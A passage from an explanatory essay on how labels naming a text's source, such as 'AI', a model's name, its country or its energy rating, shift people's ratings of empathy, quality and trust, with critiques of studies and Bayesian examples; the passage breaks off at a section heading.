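A support service deciding who should answer its messages would send everyone to the AI if it went by the ratings, but would send somewhat more than half to a person if it went by the choices. Ratings measure how good a reply seemed once people had received it, while choices measure whom they wanted to hear from.

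People's choices can rest on bad predictions, so they aren't necessarily a better guide than ratings. Rubin and colleagues also offered people an immediate AI reply or a human one after a wait, and many chose to wait. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. They may well be wrong to expect better understanding, given how well AI does on cognitive empathy. If people chose humans only because they expected better replies, trying both should change their minds. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' first three studies tried both as they went along and still favoured humans overall, although an average over all the rounds can't show whether they were starting to choose the AI more often.

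Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants, however, chose to wait just so that a human would read about their experience, even though they would get no reply. These people wanted, at least in part, for a person to know what had happened to them. Since they expected no reply, they can't have been misjudging how good it would be, and ratings of replies couldn't reveal this wish.

Ratings can therefore understate or overstate how much people want what an AI writes. Abel and Johnson's readers rated a story lower when they thought an AI had written it, yet offered about as much to read the ending. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated the AI's replies higher but chose the human more often. A researcher who wants to know which source people prefer has to let them choose one, ideally by giving something up for it, and then ask them again after they have tried both.

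### A letter of condolence

In one of Wenger and colleagues' scenarios, participants imagine going to tell their father how much they care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. Suppose a letter comes a few days later: "I'm so sorry about your dad. I know there were things you were waiting to tell him, and I think he knew them. I've been crying on and off all week. I'll come round on Thursday with dinner."

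The second sentence shows an understanding of this particular loss, whoever wrote the letter. If cognitive empathy means getting the other person's situation right, then readers can find it, or at least good evidence of it, in the words. The last two sentences, however, are claims about the sender, which may be true if a friend wrote them but are false if a chatbot did, however well written they are. This matches what Festor and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues found: the label matters less for understanding than for shared feeling.

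The author and the sender may also be different. A friend could ask ChatGPT to write the letter, then sign it and come over with dinner. People have long done something similar with printed sympathy cards, choosing, signing and posting a verse that a stranger wrote. Most experiments on empathy don't allow for this, because their labels name a single source as both author and sender.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how an AI's seemingly empathetic expressions make people feel, and proposes that they could improve human welfare. Rubin and colleagues' participants felt better after reading an AI's reply if they believed that a person had sent it, so even when empathy is judged by how readers feel, it depends on both the words and readers' beliefs about who sent them.

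*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. By the same reasoning, a low rating under an AI label doesn't prove that the letter has lost its value. But this reasoning also counts against AI, because it implies that a mourner's mistaken belief that a friend wrote the letter can't supply what a friend would have given.

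The psychologist Mark Thornton argues instead that chatbots offer "a synthesis of human empathy", according to the Association for Psychological Science, since the model learned from countless people comforting one another. That would explain why its letters sound right, but none of those people knew this father, and none of them will visit. Desmond Ong, lead author of *AI-Generated Empathy*, points out that empathy between people also builds a relationship that either of them can call on later. Han and colleagues make a related point about medicine, that a system can acknowledge a patient's distress but an identifiable professional has to be accountable for the advice.

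The letter suggests that rating forms could ask separately whether the writer understood what happened and whether the writer shares the grief. A rater who doesn't know the source can judge understanding from the text, but has to guess who the writer is to say whether the grief is shared. A single empathy score combines this judgement and this guess, and a label mainly changes the guess.

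## When the label is the name of a model

Suppose the clinic tells its patient that "GPT-5" wrote the reply, instead of "an AI". A patient who has used GPT-5 already has an opinion of it, and some people grow attached to a model they have used for months. A patient who hasn't used it may still know which company makes it and in which country. "Pro" in a model's name suggests a premium version, and "mini" suggests a cheap one.

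These associations can conflict. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes a Chinese graduate student who used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, because she feared ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more, because the Chinese government wouldn't find out.

A model's reputation can also change while the model stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT changed people's minds less if they had first read claims that it was politically biased.

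The label "AI" and a model's name have different consequences when people compare two models. If a name adds n to a model's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, then

log-odds of choosing A over B = (a − b) + (n for A's name − n for B's name)

If both responses are labeled only "AI", the two values of n are the same and cancel out. With product names, they cancel out only if raters find the names equally attractive.

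### What people expect

A name may change ratings mainly by changing what people expect. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,260 participants in total, that used short statements to raise or lower expectations of a suggestion. Higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality.

A simple way to picture this is to treat a rating as a weighted average:

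rating after use = w × expectation + (1 − w) × experience

Suppose a reader with no expectations would give an answer a 4. One reader sees a famous name and expects a 6, while another sees an obscure name and expects a 5. If w, the weight given to expectations, is 0.3, they rate the answer 4.6 and 4.3, so a 1-point gap in expectations becomes a 0.3-point gap in ratings. If w is zero, the name doesn't affect their ratings, and both give the answer a 4. If w is negative, the reader who expected more gives the lower rating out of disappointment.

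### The same models under better and worse names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment on this question in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave each of 162 American crowd workers one of six models, which were an older, a middle and a newer model from both OpenAI's GPT family and Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page introducing a model from the same family. The page listed the model's name, release year, knowledge cutoff, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the other models in the family.

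A third of participants saw a page describing the model they were about to use. Another third saw a page for a better model (their own was "oversold"), and the rest saw a page for a worse one ("undersold"). In the oversold group, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

Everyone then worked with the chatbot on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of initials into funny phrases. They rated the chatbot before the first task and after the last. The average ratings before anyone had used it were:

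| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups' ratings differ by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use, and by 0.66 for perceived intelligence. These figures probably understate the difference between the best and worst descriptions, because a third of the people in each group saw the page for the middle model. If each step up in the model family raised expectations equally, the gap between the top and bottom pages would be about 1.5 times as large.

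After the three tasks, ratings had fallen in the oversold group and risen in the undersold group, but the gap between them had not closed. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description still influenced users' ratings more than the model did.

The evidence that a gap remained is weaker than the evidence for the gap at the start. The paper gives no effect size or significance test for the difference after use. It shows that ratings fell further the more a page oversold a model, but the weighted average predicts this even when w is zero, since people who start higher have further to fall. The pattern therefore shows that the ratings moved closer together, but not whether they would have become equal.

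The groups also used different models. Two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family, because only a weak model can be oversold by two steps, and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. Only the two middle models were both oversold and undersold, with 18 people in each group.

This imbalance makes the lasting gap more impressive, because the oversold group still gave higher ratings after using mostly weaker models. But it makes another finding harder to interpret. When writing funny phrases, people in the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was about twice as close to the chatbot's own wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but people with a weaker model may have had to ask again more often, whatever it was called.

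### Did the description affect the work?

GPT-5 graded the finished work from 1 to 5. Better models led to better work. The description of the model had no detectable effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The published regression implies that, with the same model, users whose model was oversold produced work about 0.27 standard deviations better than users whose model was undersold. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so believing they had a better model could have improved people's work considerably or made it slightly worse.

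The grades were also imprecise. In a sample that three people also graded, GPT-5's grades had an average correlation of only 0.30 with theirs, and the three people's grades correlated no more strongly with one another.

The paper found that the quality of someone's work didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations did predict it, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. Expectations may well matter more than the quality of the work, but imprecise grades would weaken any link between quality and opinion. Asking whether a model met someone's expectations is also close to asking how their opinion of it changed.

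The researchers didn't correct their p-values for the number of tests. The starting gap in perceived intelligence has a p-value of 0.0009 and would easily remain significant after a correction. The gap in usefulness and ease has a p-value of 0.029 and would not, because correcting for just the two measures would require a p-value below 0.025.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the model's name, because the page also showed scores. Someone who had never heard of Claude 3 could see from the scores that it was the weakest of the three. The researchers also didn't ask what participants already thought of the models. They could separate the effects of the name and the scores by showing one group only the name, another only the scores under an invented name, and a third both.

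### Choosing the greener model

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) studied a different kind of information about a model, its energy use. They asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two versions of a fictional model called "GREGALE". One was rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy rating like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star version and a B for the three-star one.

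The energy rating raised the share of people who chose the greener, three-star version from 4.7% to 39.3%. Both versions were in fact GPT-4o mini. Yet among people who saw the energy rating, those who chose the three-star version were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star version (a median score of 5.33 against 6.00) and thought the quality was lower (5.00 against 5.33). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who chose the five-star version would be more satisfied about 63% of the time.

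Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect a weaker model experience one. Everyone used the same model, which rules out a real difference in capability. But while the researchers randomly assigned the energy rating, participants chose the version themselves, so the 68 people who picked the greener version may have differed from the 105 who didn't. For example, the energy rating had more influence on people who cared about the environment, and they might be less pleased with any chatbot.

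The researchers compared only people who saw the energy rating, but this doesn't solve the problem, because those people still chose freely. A fairer test would compare everyone who saw the rating with everyone who didn't. If choosing the greener version lowers satisfaction, people who saw the rating should be slightly less satisfied on average, because more of them chose that version.

But that test would be weak. The energy rating changed the choice of only about 35% of people. If the effect on their satisfaction were 0.46 standard deviations, about the size of the gap between the two groups of choosers, it would shrink to 0.16 in the full comparison. A study this size would detect an effect that small only about a third of the time. The energy rating might also affect satisfaction directly, by making people who chose the F-rated version feel guilty.

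A better experiment would ask people which version they prefer and then randomly assign which one they believe they are using. The greener version would still have both a B for energy and only three stars, so the experimenter would have to vary the two ratings separately to learn which one lowered satisfaction.

### An American or a Chinese model

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) recruited 403 American adults, a sample that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They randomly assigned half to read about "DiscoveryAI", a new model from an American company, and half to read about "ZhengheAI", a new model from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both names were invented, so neither had a reputation of its own.

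Participants then debated the chatbot for three rounds on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot was GPT-4o in both groups, and it always argued against the participant's opinion.

Before the debate, people rated the Chinese model 0.26 standard deviations lower on *human-like trust*, which covers whether a model seems honest and well-meaning. They trusted the two models equally to do their job well, which may be partly because both descriptions used the phrase "state-of-the-art".

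The debates moved people toward the chatbot's position by an average of 10.4 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot's labelled country of origin made no significant difference to this shift. Liu and colleagues also ruled out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more, their threshold for a meaningful difference. That is about 5 points based on the published figures, or half the average shift. The Chinese label could therefore have reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness by a quarter without contradicting the result, so the phrase "does not depend on their perceived national origin" in the paper's title is too strong.

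The evidence that the country made no difference is also weakest for surveillance, the topic on which Americans might be most wary of a Chinese model. The surveillance results were 3.5 times as probable if the country made no difference as if it did, compared with about 14 times for the social media results.

In a smaller experiment, the model's country did matter. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, showed 139 people in Singapore a false health story, then showed it again with a warning that it had been "marked fake by" either a "U.S.-based" or a "China-based" AI model. Overall, belief in the story fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a 5-point scale, but the size of the fall differed by about 0.32 points between the two warnings. Chua and Han relate this difference to America's reputation for open media and China's for regulated media.

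The researchers recruited a small sample, partly through participants' own contacts, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the two results may be compatible. The American participants heard arguments that they could judge for themselves, whereas the warning in Singapore gave a verdict without reasons, so readers had little to judge it by except who had issued it. With empathy, too, labels mattered least for qualities that readers could check in the text.

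### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o, the older model that many people used in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model was cold and robotic, and within about a day OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. According to VentureBeat, some people treated GPT-4o as a companion or therapist. One Reddit user called GPT-4.5, another retired model, "my only friend".

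The complaints could have been about GPT-5's answers or about the loss of a familiar model. An anonymous developer built a website where visitors compared two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-4o, and picked the better one. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the site showed them which model they had chosen more often. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5, though many had preferred GPT-4o.

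Such a test can surprise someone who is sure they prefer one model. But one person's result could easily be due to chance. Someone with no preference has about a one in three chance of choosing the same model at least 7 times out of 10. The posted results are also a poor guide to users in general, because people may be more likely to share a result that surprised them or proved them right.

The test also left out some of the warmer, more expansive style that GPT-4o's fans missed, because the developer told both models to give short answers without formatting. This kept the test blind, since the models would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart. But fans could choose GPT-5 on the website and still be right that they preferred talking to GPT-4o.

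More formal comparisons also found the two models close. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, asked evaluators to compare conversations with "Model A" and "Model B", and they slightly preferred GPT-4o. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people rated replies to requests for personal advice and gave GPT-4o slightly higher scores on almost every quality, but the two models did about equally well when people ranked the replies from best to worst overall.

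None of this measures how much the names matter. Suppose GPT-5 wins 53% of blind votes. With the names showing, it might win 60% because people expect a newer model to be better, or 45% because they are attached to GPT-4o. The blind result is compatible with both because it carries no information about λ, the strength of the labels in the model from the second section.

The website could have measured λ by randomly showing some visitors the true names and others the names swapped. About 1,600 independent votes in each condition would be enough to detect a shift of 5 percentage points 80% of the time, though more would be needed if each visitor voted several times. The swapped condition matters because people who see true names may also look for the style they associate with each model.

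### How much direct evidence is there?

No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of a model's name directly, by randomly assigning the names of real, competing models to the same responses and asking people to rate the responses. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on fixed texts, but the raters were those three models, not people.

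The closest experiment with human raters is in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults health advice on cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing, crediting the same advice to a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse". People found the advice more credible when it was credited to the human nurse than to either AI.

Comparing ChatGPT with the AI nurse comes close to testing the effect of a product name, but the two also differ in supposed expertise. The researchers described the AI nurse as custom-trained on medical data and ChatGPT as a general system not built for clinical use. If people trusted one more, they might be reacting to the brand or to the specialisation. People who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent, which suggests that people also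 have associations with the word "nurse" itself.

An earlier study, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), used page design as the label. It showed readers texts in several designs, including ChatGPT's own interface, and found no substantial difference in how competent or trustworthy readers thought the source was. The study dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release, when readers had had little time to form an opinion of it. It also didn't compare one model with another.

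The experiments each lack at least one part of a direct test:

| Study | Compared real model names? | Same text for all raters? | Label assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Yes, with scores | No, each person had their own conversation | Yes |
| Klesel and Messer | No, one invented name | No, each person had their own conversation | No, people chose |
| Liu and colleagues | No, two invented names | No, each person had their own conversation | Yes |
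| Chua and Han | No, only countries | Yes | Yes |
| Landrum and colleagues | No, ChatGPT against an unnamed "AI nurse" | Yes | Yes |

It is reasonable to believe that names change what people expect of a model, because the experiment with GPT and Claude models found this before participants had used the models. The size of the effect on ratings of a particular response is unknown. It may be smaller than the starting gaps of 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations, because a rater who has read the response can also judge the response itself. None of these studies varied price on its own or measured the effect of attachment to a model.

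The missing experiment would be cheap to run. A researcher could take the clinic's reply to the patient, along with a few dozen others, and show each under the name of a leading model, an outdated one or an invented one, or simply as "an AI". If each person rated one reply, about 400 people per label would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two labels. The researcher could also ask people beforehand what they think of each model, mixing in questions about other products to hide the purpose, to see whether the effect depends on the name's reputation.

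## Is a label effect an error?

Many researchers call label effects "bias", which implies that raters are making a mistake. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The rater had to judge a property of the text.
2. The label gives no information about that property.
3. The label changed the rating.
4. So the change is an error.

A well-run experiment can establish the third premise, and the conclusion follows if the first two are also true. So anyone who thinks raters are right to react to a label must reject one of the first two.

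Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, apply a similar argument to peer review. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed only the section on how the authors used AI. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers, and all six gave lower ratings when the section said that AI had done all the work. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

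Leysen and colleagues accept that a reviewer may have reason to doubt an AI agent's experiments, but they argue that the reviewer should then examine the data and code, not lower the rating without checking. Many conferences already hide authors' names so that reviewers judge only the paper, and few people would want a reviewer to mark a paper down because a master's student had collected the data. Leysen and colleagues tested AI models, but they ask the same question about "any reviewer, human or AI".

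Their argument is persuasive when the reviewer can check the work. But a reviewer with one free evening and no access to the data still has to give a rating, and knowing who ran the experiments may help. Hiding authors' names also doesn't show that names are uninformative, because a conference might hide them to be fair to newcomers even if famous laboratories produced more reliable papers.

### Questions about the writer

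The first premise is false when the question is about the writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, for example, readers rated the supposed writer, not the text. Someone who learns that the writer used AI to write most of a letter has learned something about the person they are rating. If they then give a lower rating, it may be harsh, but they are still answering the question.

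*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) uses signalling theory to explain why authorship can be evidence of sincerity. In this theory, a message is more credible when it requires more effort or sacrifice from the sender. An apology that took an evening to write is some evidence of regret, because someone who didn't care probably wouldn't have bothered. If AI can write the same apology in seconds, people who aren't sorry can send it as easily as people who are, so it is weaker evidence of regret.

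*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this account. People read human-written Airbnb profiles, some of which were labelled as AI-written. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. If every host uses AI, its use doesn't distinguish one host from another. But a mixture also lets people compare the two kinds of profile, which could produce the same result without any reasoning about effort.

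A reply can sound responsible even if nobody will be accountable when its advice turns out to be wrong, so raters also can't judge accountability from the wording alone.

The first premise holds for narrower questions, such as whether a reply is clear or an argument is valid. But many rating forms use vaguer questions, such as how good a reply is. If a rater thinks a good reply is one that somebody cared enough to write, they haven't misread the question. To show that raters made an error, researchers need to ask about something that the text alone determines.

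### When the source is evidence

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* states the second premise, that a source label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". But a category can be evidence when some categories of source are more reliable than others. The clinic's patient probably can't check whether high potassium readings often come from the way a sample was handled, but if the patient knows how often nurses and AI systems get such questions right, it would be strange to ignore that.

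Bayes' rule shows how much difference it should make:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a right answer looks convincing / chance that a wrong answer looks convincing)

Suppose that nurses get 90% of such questions right and the AI gets 80% right. Right answers look convincing to this patient 80% of the time, and wrong ones 40% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) A convincing answer therefore doubles the odds:

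| Source | Chance of being right, before reading | Odds before reading | Odds after reading a convincing answer | Chance of being right, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% |
| AI | 80% | 4 | 8 | 88.9% |

The patient should be about 6 percentage points less confident in the AI's answer, even if the two answers are word for word the same.

Now suppose the patient gives the nurse's answer a 95% chance of being right and the AI's only 60%. Halving the AI's odds of 1.5 gives the odds before reading, which are 0.75, or a 43% chance. The patient is treating the AI as if it got most of these questions wrong, despite knowing that it gets 80% right. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, but this is far too much.

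The justified difference also depends on how well the reader can judge the answer. Suppose right answers look convincing to a doctor 95% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. If an answer looks convincing, the odds that it is right are multiplied by 19, so the doctor should be 99.4% confident in it if it came from the nurse and 98.7% confident if it came from the AI. The label now justifies a difference of less than one percentage point, and it would justify none if the doctor could check the answer completely.

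A label can also affect how much readers should trust their own impressions. Suppose the AI's wrong answers are unusually fluent and look convincing to the patient 60% of the time instead of 40%. A convincing answer from the AI then raises the odds that it is right by only a third, so the patient's confidence should be 84.2%. An unconvincing answer is also weaker evidence that it is wrong. A rational reader might therefore become more doubtful of claims that look true and less doubtful of claims that look false. The AI notice in the Chinese experiment on food safety posts had this effect, so the result doesn't prove that those readers reasoned badly.

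In experiments, the researcher usually assigns the labels at random, so the label carries no information about the text, but raters don't know this. A rater can reason correctly and still give an inaccurate rating because the researcher gave them a false label.

Even a justified adjustment can mislead someone who uses the ratings to find out which source is better. If raters mark the AI's answers down because of its record, the ratings will partly reflect that record. A researcher who treats the ratings as new evidence against the AI counts the same information twice.

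### What a track record cannot justify

A source's record may help a reader judge whether a claim is true, but it can't change how clear a sentence is or whether an argument is valid. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, tested this with 505 Americans. After a brief introduction to logical fallacies, each person rated 32 comments on news stories for logical accuracy, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. People had all written the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four labels, or none. The fallacious comments received these average ratings:

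| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. The flaws were in the arguments themselves, which participants could read. The first two premises therefore hold, and the label effect is an error.

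The main problem was that people rated bad arguments too highly when they thought a human had written them, so it would be misleading to call this a bias against AI. Ratings under the AI label were close to those with no label, and people who saw the AI label or no label were better at spotting bad arguments than people who saw the human label. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they read less carefully. This label effect is much larger than most label effects on quality, so it needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

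Another objection to using the source as evidence is that reputations go out of date. If the AI in the Bayesian example improves from 80% to 95%, a patient who finds its answer convincing should be 97.4% confident in it, more than the 94.7% for the nurse's. A patient who still believes the old figure will be 88.9% confident and prefer the nurse's answer. Using a record is reasonable only if it is fairly current, and AI models change faster than most people's experience of them. What people expect of a named model, for example, may come from its predecessor.

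A source's track record can't justify every change in standards. Haverals and Martin report that evaluators praised a feature under one label and faulted the same feature under the other. Knowing that a source makes more mistakes is a reason to look harder for them, but not a reason to count a strength as a mistake. The exception is a feature whose value depends on intention, such as an odd line break, which may be a deliberate choice by a poet but an accident in a machine's output.

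Researchers could find out how much of a label effect is justified by telling raters how often each source had been right on similar questions. They could then compare the raters' confidence with the confidence calculated from Bayes' rule. If raters still marked the AI down as much when its record matched the nurse's, its record couldn't be the reason for the lower ratings.

### Five texts

The case for ignoring the label is strongest for a mathematical proof. If a reader has followed every step, or software has checked them all, who wrote the proof makes no difference to its validity. A reader who can't follow a long proof may still use the author's record to judge whether it is likely to be correct. But that reader has no reason to call a page less clear after learning that an AI wrote it.

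Computer code is similar, except that tests rarely cover everything, so a program may pass them all and still contain a security flaw. If code from a particular source often has such flaws, the label is a good reason to inspect the program more closely, and perhaps to trust it less until someone has. But if the tests measured the program's speed, the label does not justify rating it as slower than the result.

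Medical advice is harder for most readers to check, so the source's record matters more. Han and colleagues propose *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system according to its proven ability, its uncertainty and whether anyone is accountable for it. By this standard, a label that lowers trust may help or harm. They cite an American experiment in which people trusted physicians less, and were less inclined to seek care from them, when the physicians' profiles mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis. Whether this reaction was a mistake depends partly on how accurate the assisted diagnoses are. If they are at least as accurate as other diagnoses, the label could keep patients away from care they need.

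People disagree about what a reader should judge in a poem. Haverals and Martin contrast Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author", which argued that a text's meaning doesn't depend on its author, with research showing that readers use an author's assumed intentions to interpret a text. In one study they cite, people found the same metaphors more meaningful when told they were by a famous poet than when told they were by a computer program. On Barthes's view, this looks like an error. But if a poem is partly an act of communication, a line about burying a child means something different when it comes from a grieving parent, although its metre and rhyme stay the same. An experiment can measure how much the label changes a reader's response, but it can't show which view of poetry is right.

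The case for using the label is strongest for something like a condolence letter, because much of the letter's value lies in what it shows about the sender. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, studied how people judge someone who hands tasks to AI. According to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, their six studies had nearly 4,000 British participants and covered tasks ranging from computer code to a marriage proposal. People thought worse of those who used AI, especially for personal tasks.

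Even here, readers can overreact. A friend writing in a second language may spend an hour on a letter and then ask an AI to correct the grammar. The recipient would be wrong to conclude from the AI's involvement that the friend made no effort, though it is reasonable to consider how the friend wrote the letter.

### If people will know the source

Labelled ratings also have a practical use, whether or not the label effect is an error. If a clinic's patients will know that they are talking to a chatbot, the clinic can better predict their reactions by asking raters who also know. Blind ratings might overestimate how much patients will like the chatbot. Wenger and colleagues gave participants accurate labels partly for this reason, since people looking for empathy usually know whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot.

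This knowledge is now more common in the European Union because Article 50 of the AI Act sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the duty to disclose chatbots should help people calibrate their trust. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, except that companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

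The rules treat different texts differently:

- **Chatbots:** The provider must design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. If a nurse properly reviews the AI's draft and sends it to the patient, this duty doesn't apply.
- **Published text on matters of public interest:** The publisher must disclose that AI generated or altered the text, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough.
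- **Novels and private letters:** An AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't need a visible label, and neither does private correspondence.

The exception for reviewed text affects what readers can infer from a label. In the headline experiment described earlier, readers seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant no human had supervised the work. Under Article 50, a news site that labels only what the law requires will label articles that lack either a proper review or someone responsible for them. Its readers would have good reason to trust the labelled articles less, even if first drafts by AI and by humans had equally many mistakes.

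Where the law requires no visible label, the practical argument is weaker. *Is it Cake or is it AI* (2026), a systematic review, finds that people generally don't tell AI from human content reliably better than chance. Many readers of an unlabelled novel won't know its source, so ratings from people who also don't know it may predict their reactions better. Machine-readable marks change this only if a website or app shows readers what they mean.

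Labelled ratings also predict reactions only while people's attitudes stay roughly the same, so last year's ratings may no longer apply as patients get used to AI replies. Even a good prediction of how patients will react doesn't show that the reaction is justified. If patients distrust a correct reply, the clinic may need to explain it better or have a nurse confirm it, even though a less accurate reply might get higher ratings.

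Each kind of rating therefore answers a different question:

| Ratings | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Blind | How good does the text seem to people who don't know its source? |
| With true labels | How will people respond if they know the source? |
| The same text under different labels | How much does the stated source change their response? |

The clinic can't tell from these ratings alone whether the advice about potassium is correct, so it needs a doctor to check the advice against the medical evidence. It can then see whether the label moves patients' confidence closer to the doctor's finding or further from it.

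## Hiding the source from raters, and when they guess it anyway

A clinic that wants raters to judge only the words of its replies can delete every mention of nurses and AI, but raters may still guess the source, rightly or wrongly. One rater sees a tidy list of possible causes and decides that a chatbot wrote the reply, while another assumes without thinking about it that a nurse did. Both rate the reply with an author in mind, and the clinic doesn't know which author each rater assumed.

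Researchers call withholding the source *blinding*, whether or not raters guess it anyway. In peer review, for example, removing authors' names from papers can hide who wrote them from people much better than from a language model. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave 20 researchers the titles and abstracts of machine learning papers, along with five possible authors for each. The researchers ranked the true author first in 11% of cases, worse than chance. A language model with the same information did so in 42%.

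### What readers assume without a label

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* tested human-written posts that an AI had refined. The researchers took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rework each one under four prompts. Each of 214 participants rated one original post and three altered ones. The instructions didn't mention AI. After rating all four posts, participants saw them again and said whether they thought a person had written each one without AI.

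The alterations hardly changed the ratings. Trustworthiness rose by 0.016 points on a 5-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125. The guesses were as follows:

| True source | Guessed human | Guessed AI | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 144 | 48 | 22 |
| AI-altered | 275 | 276 | 91 |

Only 49.1% of the guesses were right, and the researchers conclude that readers couldn't reliably detect the alterations. That figure slightly understates the readers' ability, because they assumed a human author when in doubt, and three-quarters of the posts were altered, so their default answer was usually wrong. They thought 67% of the original posts were purely human but only 43% of the altered ones, a gap too large to put down to chance. They could therefore detect some difference between the two groups, but not well enough to judge individual posts reliably.

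The researchers think the ratings didn't change because readers noticed so little. Alternatively, the AI may have improved the posts a little while suspicion lowered their ratings by about as much. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the altered posts lower than the originals. But they said this after the guessing task, which may have affected how they remembered their ratings.

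Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found that they couldn't reliably tell news articles by six language models from those by people. Averages like this can hide a few people who are very good at spotting AI text. Dibia cites a study in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

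In his own study of Amazon reviews, 38 of 863 critical reviews suggested, unprompted, that an AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as AI-made pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. But 7 of the 36 accusations that could be classified came with no evidence, and two were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In the computer security category, all six accusations were about exam guides, which have to follow a published list of topics and so tend to be formulaic whoever writes them.

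Reviews that alleged AI authorship also complained far more about shallow content than other critical reviews did (a Cohen's d of 0.90). These readers may have judged the book more harshly because they suspected an AI, or they may have suspected an AI because they found the book shallow. The second explanation must at least partly account for the two older books. Dibia looked for suspicion only in reviews of one to three stars, so his figures can't show how often satisfied readers also suspect an AI.

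### Liking a text and thinking that a person wrote it

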